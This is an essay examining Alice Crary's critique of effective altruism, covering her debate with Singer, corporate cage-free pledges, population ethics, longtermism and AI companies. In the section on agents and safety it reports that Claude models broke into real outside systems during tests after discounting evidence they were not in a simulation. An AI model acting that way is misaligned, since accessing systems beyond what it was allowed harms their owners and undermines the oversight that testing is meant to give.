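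Crary replied that she did not object to trials, which she called the gold standard. She said that turning a trial's results into a programme that works elsewhere takes a different kind of expertise, which development specialists had and GiveWell's founders lacked. Singer answered that experienced people run the trials in real places and that GiveWell only gathers the results. This doesn't fully answer her, since a programme that works in one district can fail in the next. But following up on programmes, which Singer also recommended, can reveal such failures.

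Singer said that nothing in EA rules out a high-risk "moonshot", because a small chance of an enormous benefit can have a high expected value. Gruen, who joined the questioners, objected that people need the money before there is any evidence that a moonshot will succeed. Singer agreed that this was difficult, but thought there could still be evidence about the chances. Crary said that effective altruists didn't seem to consider efforts such as Fridays for Future and the Standing Rock protests at all.

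Crary may be right about protest movements, but EA's interests are wider than she suggests. A forum post on the debate, *Alice Crary's Bad Criticisms Of Effective Altruism*, notes that effective altruists supported criminal justice reform until they judged other work more effective. It also points out that most longtermist projects can't be tested in trials, so it is odd to accuse the movement of both funding them and caring only about trials. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), 71 per cent of the money it directed that year, $303 million, went to programmes other than those of its top charities, and its work included advisory support for governments.

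Crary several times called Singer's views reasonable but said they weren't what EA had actually been. She asked what was still distinctive about the movement if it had learned to use other kinds of evidence. Singer answered that before GiveWell nobody had rated charities by their impact. Chappell (2024), in *'Open to Debate' Singer/Crary EA debate*, was unimpressed by her way of arguing, and he expanded his comments that August in a post on his blog, Good Thoughts. He has a point, because Crary treats the sensible parts of EA as not really EA, but he does something similar when he treats its mistakes as incidental to it.

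### What criticism might cost

Chappell asked both speakers about moral risk. He asked Singer which possible mistake about EA worried him most, and he asked Crary whether she worried about the effects of arguing against effectiveness. Singer named Deaton's objection that aid lets governments avoid providing health care, but said he would need very strong evidence to stop supporting aid for that reason. Crary said she couldn't quite answer the question as asked, because it presupposed a notion of effectiveness that she thought too narrow. She gave the example of the women's property campaign and said she wanted a more inclusive approach.

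The question drew on an argument in Chappell's paper. He wrote that, on the best available evidence, every $5,000 given to GiveWell's top charities saves a child's life, so if a critic persuades one person not to take a job that would have led to donations of $50,000 a year, about ten more people will die each year. He concludes that EA's political opponents "have very likely caused the deaths of a great many children", in the sense that the children would otherwise have lived. GiveWell now puts the average cost per life saved at between $3,500 and $5,500 for its four top programmes, so $50,000 would save between nine and fourteen lives.

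He gives evidence for the cost of saving a life, but none that anyone gave less after reading Crary or her co-editors. The deaths, if they happened, would not make her argument false, and he agrees that academics should judge claims mainly on their merits. But the question was fair to ask someone who wants people to abandon EA, and she didn't answer it. She could have answered without conceding much. She accepts that it is often right to aim at improving other people's welfare, so she could have urged donors to keep paying for mosquito nets but give up the idea that this does the most good.

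### Did the companies keep their promises?

Crary and Singer disagreed about whether companies kept the animal welfare pledges that EA-backed groups had won from them, which is fairly easy to check. Crary said that companies often failed to keep their pledges, while Singer recalled a recent study in which over 90 per cent of companies had kept theirs.

His figure was slightly too high at the time, at least for eggs. The Baja Post's *New Data Shows 89% of Cage-Free Egg Commitments Are Fulfilled* (2024) reports that the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal protection groups, found that companies had fulfilled 89 per cent of the cage-free pledges due by 2023. Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* gives a figure of 92 per cent for pledges due by 2024.

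Neither figure covers pledges due in 2025, where the record looks worse. Mukha (2026) reports in *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* that most companies that promised to switch in China by 2025 haven't done so. Campaigners quoted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026) list ten international companies that by early November 2026 had not confirmed meeting their 2025 pledges in Asia. One of them, the hotel group IHG, reported that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels were in line with its pledge in 2025, but none in Greater China were. Unilever, which the alliance had praised in its report the year before, says it will drop its goal of using only cage-free eggs worldwide. In the United States, the supermarket chain Kroger also missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. Ohlemeier (2026) reports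 in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* that Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods removed their pledges, while Hershey and Campbell's kept theirs.

So Singer was close to right about the pledges that had come due when he spoke, and Crary's "often" fits the later ones better, especially in Asia. The percentages are of companies, not hens, so a huge retailer's failure counts the same as a small bakery's. A kept pledge also doesn't prove that a campaign worked. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that legislation may explain some of the change, since ten American states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them.

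Crary would have a further objection even if every company complied. In his review, Chappell picked out one chapter as by far the most constructive in the book. It warns that cage-free campaigns can be especially harmful where factory farms are not yet everywhere. In India, for example, they steer city shoppers towards eggs from a slightly better factory farm, although traditionally kept hens roam freely all their lives and are much better off. Chappell welcomed this as evidence that a campaign might be ineffective or even counterproductive in a particular place. Someone who knows Indian farming would be among the first to notice such a problem.

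### Pettigrew's middle position

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew wanted to persuade each side that the other had something to offer. His *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* begins with the editors' claim that EA is committed to strict impartiality and so conflicts with an ethics of care. Pettigrew denies that EA needs this commitment, because someone who counts a neighbour's good ten times as heavily as a stranger's should still send money abroad if it would do more than ten times as much good there.

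Pettigrew's example is Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease. Adams thinks Singer was obviously required to pay, and she criticizes him for saying later that it was probably not the best use of the money. Pettigrew estimates that nursing care in Britain costs about £800 a week, or roughly £200,000 over five years, and that effective altruists would expect the same sum to prevent the deaths of fifty children. He says that Singer was perhaps permitted to spend it on his mother, but that it is understandable that the figures gave him doubts. In Pettigrew's experience, effective altruists feel no less than other people do about those close to them, and feel more about strangers. He says they try to take "the view from everywhere" instead of the view from nowhere.

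This is a better reply to Adams than to Crary. Pettigrew asks how much weight a son may give his mother, whereas Crary argued that a son or daughter can see what a parent needs and a detached observer can't. Someone could accept Crary's claim and still think fifty deaths too many. Pettigrew also answers the political criticism by arguing that when rich people mostly know other rich people, looking after their own perpetuates inequality. He said much the same in answer to Wenar, warning that encouraging localism would "abandon those with the greatest need", in a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024).

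Pettigrew concedes more about local knowledge. Two contributors to the book, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, explain that campaigns for imitation meat will probably change little in poor Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States or outside the cities in Brazil, because people there can't afford the products and often live far from any shop that sells them. Pettigrew accepts that an evaluator should want to know this. But he rejects the stronger suggestion, which he finds in some chapters, that members of a community know so well what will work that evidence of effectiveness becomes less necessary. He thinks society is too complicated for that, even for the people it harms. The widows in Crary's example, who know what it is to lose a house, may not know whether local judges will enforce a new law.

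Pettigrew thinks radicals have most to teach EA about which possibilities to consider. To calculate an option's expected value, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability given that option, then adds up the results. Critics usually complain about the values and the probabilities. Pettigrew adds that somebody must first list the options and outcomes, and that people with similar outlooks will tend to make similar lists. Liberation movements have thought hard about other ways to organise a society. Some have also built small versions, such as communes and off-grid communities. He says effective altruists should study how these turn out, although these communities still depend on the larger society around them.

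Pettigrew doesn't think the evidence settles whether to aim at reform or revolution. He doubts that a body of evidence always fixes one correct probability for each outcome, though effective altruists sometimes write as if it did. He thinks reformers and revolutionaries have both responded rationally to what we know so far. If he is right, the answer to Chappell's dilemma can differ from person to person. A reformer and a revolutionary could have the same evidence, agree completely about what is valuable, and still reasonably disagree about whether revolution is the better bet, so they would have no single ranking to offer a donor.

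## From effective altruism to longtermism and AI

Crary's 2021 essay did not discuss longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The view was already well established at Oxford. Toby Ord had defended it in *The Precipice* in early 2020, and many of its supporters worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded there in 2005. Crary discussed it in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), after two events in 2022 had made it famous. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* became a best-seller, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt that November. FTX's charitable fund had committed $14 million to MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism.

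Journalists had accused longtermists of flattering rich donors without asking where the money came from. Crary thinks the accusation is true but incomplete, because longtermists get their uncritical attitude to existing institutions from the philosophy they share with EA. Like EA, they compare well-being from the point of view of the universe, but they extend the comparison to people who may live millions of years from now. In a note, Crary says that part of the new essay restates the composite critique of 2021. Most of what she adds concerns future people and climate change.

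### Adding happy people

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Suppose one world has 10 billion people, each with a well-being of 80, and another has 1,000 billion people, each with a well-being of 1, which makes their lives barely worth living. Total well-being is 800 billion in the first world and 1,000 billion in the second, so anyone who ranks worlds by the total must prefer the second. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Someone who ranks worlds by average well-being prefers the first, as does someone who subtracts a critical level, say 5, from each person's well-being before adding, because each life in the second world then counts as −4.

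Many people feel that how well people live matters, but how many people there are does not. Population ethicists call this the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding a happy person is in itself neither good nor bad. It is hard to apply consistently. Suppose a couple could have a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better one. If each option is exactly as good as having no child, then the two options must be equally good, but the second is plainly better.

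According to Crary, longtermists reject neutrality and hold that every additional person with a good enough life improves the world. She says they also believe that humanity lives in an unusually dangerous and promising time. Together, these claims make even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction look enormously valuable.

Crary says that the right attitude to such puzzles is "to dissolve not solve them", because they arise only for people who have adopted a detached standpoint. In her view, there is no coherent abstract question about whether creating more happy people is a moral gain, so she doesn't defend neutrality on it.

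But similar questions come up for people who are not detached. Suppose a doctor advises a woman to wait three months before conceiving, because a medicine she is taking would leave a baby with a painful but bearable illness. If she waits, she will have a different child, so waiting is not better for the one she would otherwise have had. Most people would say she has a reason to wait. She may see this by thinking as a future mother, without adding up anyone's well-being, which would fit Crary's view. But she is still comparing possible people, and calling the puzzle self-inflicted doesn't explain what her reason is.

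### Climate change and the people alive now

Crary argues that if extinction is worse than any other disaster by many orders of magnitude, preventing it could justify almost anything, including the deaths of millions. She credits Émile Torres, a former longtermist who became a prominent critic, with stressing this point. She accepts that not all longtermists contemplate such measures but finds few safeguards against them in the theory.

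Bostrom's figures show why she worries. He took 10¹⁶ as a conservative estimate of the number of future lives on Earth. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. Yannick Fritz quotes this calculation in Umbau's *Philosophy Against the Present*. MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves once wrote in a paper that we can often "simply ignore" the effects of actions in the first 100 or even 1,000 years when evaluating them. Torres attacked the passage in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), and Fritz notes that a later version of the paper omits it.

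Ord and MacAskill rank climate change below AI and engineered pathogens because they think it less likely to kill everyone. MacAskill's best guess is that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming. Crary calls this chillingly casual. She objects that an interest in extinction makes it seem less important that climate change is already killing and displacing people, many of them from racialised and Indigenous groups. Estimating who would survive isn't callous in itself, and climate scientists can dispute the estimate, but using it to decide whom to help raises a moral problem.

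She also objects on longtermists' own terms. Ord thinks environmental damage could lead to extinction indirectly, by causing political instability that makes other dangers worse. Crary asks why an indirect risk should be less urgent. It could be just as urgent if the damage made a fatal war or pandemic sufficiently more likely, so Ord's ranking depends on a rough estimate that it doesn't. She suspects that AI ranks higher partly because it looks like a problem longtermists' tools could fix. The remedies they consider for climate change, such as clean energy, geoengineering and emissions agreements, all leave the present economy in place. MacAskill writes that he favours "systemic change" and that companies like Shell need to go out of business, but Crary dismisses this as empty rhetoric because he then recommends donating to effective non-profits.

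Singer offered a milder alternative. He doubts that we live at a uniquely important moment, and he recommends helping people escape poverty and get an education, which would be good whether or not we do. Crary also wants more attention to present suffering, but she rejects Singer's alternative because she thinks the composite critique counts against EA with or without longtermism. Her new essay adds little to persuade readers whom that critique didn't convince in 2021.

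### Chappell's moderate longtermism

Chappell defends longtermism in the same paper where he presents his dilemma about systemic change. His defense answers the philosopher Kieran Setiya, not Crary. Crary had praised Setiya's critique of MacAskill but thought it was not critical enough.

Chappell denies that longtermists must reject neutrality about happy lives. Some longtermists think extra happy lives are neutral but extra miserable lives are bad, so they try to prevent futures full of suffering. Crary's account of what distinguishes longtermism leaves out these longtermists. Chappell also cites an argument by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that reducing the risk of global catastrophe is probably worth the cost even if we count only the benefits to people already alive.

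He himself thinks that additional good lives are good. If they were merely neutral, he argues, the prospect of a utopia would be no better than that of a lifeless rock, and a good enough party for people alive today could make up for human extinction. But unlike a total utilitarian, he does not treat creating a happy life as interchangeable with improving an existing one. He recommends the view that we have strong reasons to care about people who already exist and weaker reasons to create more good lives.

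This answers a claim Crary made later. In a March 2026 lecture at the New School, published in part by Public Seminar (2026), she said that longtermists judge futures by total well-being. She described eight billion people living meaningful, democratic lives for millennia before peacefully dying out, and said longtermists would think this far worse than a cosmic future of trillions of posthumans with barely tolerable lives. Chappell's view doesn't imply this ranking. In 2023 Crary had more fairly described the future longtermists hope for as one in which people flourish. In the lecture she also invited the audience to compare two whole futures, although she had said that the calculations behind such comparisons were empty.

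Chappell's view gives less protection to people alive now. Even if an existing person counts a hundred times as much as a possible one, Bostrom's figures imply that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million living people. Chappell accepts the general point that weaker reasons can add up when enough is at stake. His version of EA is compatible with moral rules against harming people, so it can forbid killing anyone for the sake of the future. But such rules do not help a child who dies of malaria because a donor funded AI research instead of mosquito nets, and donors make choices like that far more often than anyone proposes killing people for the sake of the future.

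Chappell responds to the repugnant conclusion by arguing that the same problem arises within one life. Most people agree that more good time can make a life better. Could enough barely pleasant centuries then outweigh eighty wonderful years? If there is a principled way to say no, Chappell thinks it should work for populations too. If there isn't, denying that new lives are good won't get rid of the problem. One could object that a single person gets both the good years and the dull ones, whereas in a population they go to different people. (Crary cites John Rawls's similar complaint that utilitarians don't take the distinction between persons seriously.) But the argument counts against Crary's claim that these puzzles come from detachment. Patients have to weigh quantity against quality in their own lives when they decide whether to accept a treatment that would give them more years in worse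 health.

### Moral cover for AI companies

By October 2025 Crary had turned to AI, in a Dublin lecture that UCD announced as *If you’re not outraged about AI, you’re not paying attention* (2025). Crary (2026) summarised the argument in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a talk on 17 April. AI companies say they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), machines with human-level intelligence in all or most domains. Longtermists treat this as the most important project in history, because it could lead either to a glorious future or to extinction. Compared with those stakes, the harm the companies do now looks small, so Crary concludes that longtermism gives them moral cover.

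Crary traces longtermism to transhumanism, the hope that technology will let people overcome disease, ageing and other human limits. Bostrom joined a transhumanist email list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2003 he argued that colonising space would be so valuable that reducing the risks to it should be our top moral priority. Ord was working with him by 2006, before EA existed. In 2023 Crary called longtermism an "outgrowth" of EA, but in 2026 she said it came first. In the March lecture she adopted Mollie Gleiberman's description of it as EA's parent.

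Bostrom's idea is older than EA, and EA's founders knew him. This doesn't establish that EA came from his idea, since the drowning-child argument and the wish to compare charities had other origins. We also can't judge whether longtermism is true from its history. Chappell made this point about Elon Musk, writing that Musk's endorsement of an idea is no reason to reject it.

It is also unclear how well longtermism works as cover for companies. In her March speech to the Oxford Union, *This House Believes that Modern Philanthropy is a Tool for Reputation Laundering*, Crary (2026) said that longtermism serves both "doomers", who fear that AI could destroy humanity, and "accelerationists", who want to build it as fast as possible. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, the extreme doomer she describes, wants to stop AI research and would bomb rogue data centres, a position that gives companies little cover.

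Her suspicion makes more sense when it concerns people in or close to AI companies, and some critics who take extinction seriously share it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at these companies might risk human extinction for a cosmos of blissful AIs. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that EA has grown too close to the companies. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) expects Anthropic's stock-market listing to bring EA billions of dollars. One can worry about these ties without accepting Crary's view of moral knowledge.

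### Agents, safety and the calls for a slowdown

Crary gives a separate reason to doubt that AGI is coming. Companies hope that language models will improve themselves and set off explosive technological growth. She says this would require agency, the ability to step back from an impulse to believe or do something and ask whether one should. She sees no reason to expect language models to acquire agency, and calls faith that it will simply emerge "more religious than scientific".

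Engineers use "agent" differently, to mean a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and adjusting to the results. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, dozens of such agents directed by one researcher had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This doesn't prove that they can step back in Crary's sense. But writing and testing better AI software seems more like proving a theorem than like examining one's conscience, so AI may be able to improve itself without the kind of agency she means.

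An AI can also do harm by failing to step back. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests in September 2026 and the preceding months. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they weren't. Someone who stepped back to weigh that evidence might have stopped.

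These break-ins also suggest that Crary draws too sharp a contrast between AI safety and AI ethics. She says safety addresses only the risk from a theoretical rogue AGI, while ethics deals with actual harms such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and data centres' energy use. She accuses doomers of often trying to block rules against these harms. Her evidence in the talk is a remark that such issues are not "as existentially serious" as machines taking over, which she attributes in the March lecture to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The remark is a ranking of the dangers and doesn't show that anyone blocked a rule.

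In April Crary also said that Donald Trump's second term had seen a shift from doomerism to accelerationism. By September this no longer described what the heads of the leading AI companies were saying. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk had backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed compulsory outside testing and government power to block risky training, though he opposes a general pause. The Trump administration, by contrast, attacked EA for promoting AI "doom", according to Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*.

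Crary might see the executives' calls for limits as another attempt to polish their image. That suspicion is reasonable, since they had talked about safety for years while building ever larger models. But if racing to build models and asking for limits both count as evidence of moral cover, it is hard to say what a company could do to prove her wrong.

### Who took up the 2021 essay

The essay had some influence on later left criticism of longtermism, mostly through one phrase. In *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, an October 2022 review of MacAskill's book in The New Republic, Alexander Zaitchik quoted Crary as saying that EA works by "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". He used this to sum up the older complaints about EA, but quoted Torres on the dangers of longtermism itself. Fritz later applied the same words to longtermists, whom Crary had not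 been discussing. He cites her essay directly as well as Zaitchik's review, but relies far more on Torres. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, draws on Crary's 2023 essay and the book she co-edited.

Torres developed a separate critique. Torres's Current Affairs article came out on 28 July 2021, two days after Crary's essay, so it can hardly have depended on that essay. The traceable influence runs from Torres to Crary, who cited another of Torres's articles in 2023 and thanked Torres for helpful correspondence. In March 2026 she also thanked Torres for corrections to her Oxford Union speech.

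Their arguments also differ. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres and the magazine's editor, Nathan Robinson, complain much as Crary does that effective altruists ignore colonialism and political movements, but they don't mention her. Torres argues that nobody can predict the distant future and that it is implausible to treat the non-birth of future people as a catastrophe. The second claim takes a side in population ethics, whereas Crary rejects the question. Robinson says he is a socialist because he is a "lowercase effective altruist", meaning he cares about other people and wants to help them well. Berkey and Chappell could agree with that reasoning, if not with his politics. It concedes too much for Crary, who thinks the search for the most good is itself confused.

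Her theory of moral knowledge, the most original part of the 2021 essay, has had little influence on these writers. But it puts her in a different position from Torres when defenders of EA reply. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* points out that repugnant thought experiments are common throughout analytic ethics, and suggests that this kind of philosophy may be what Torres really objects to. Crary would probably not deny that she objects to it. In the March lecture she agreed with Iris Murdoch that English-speaking philosophers had never properly challenged the picture of a world without value that she thinks utilitarians rely on.
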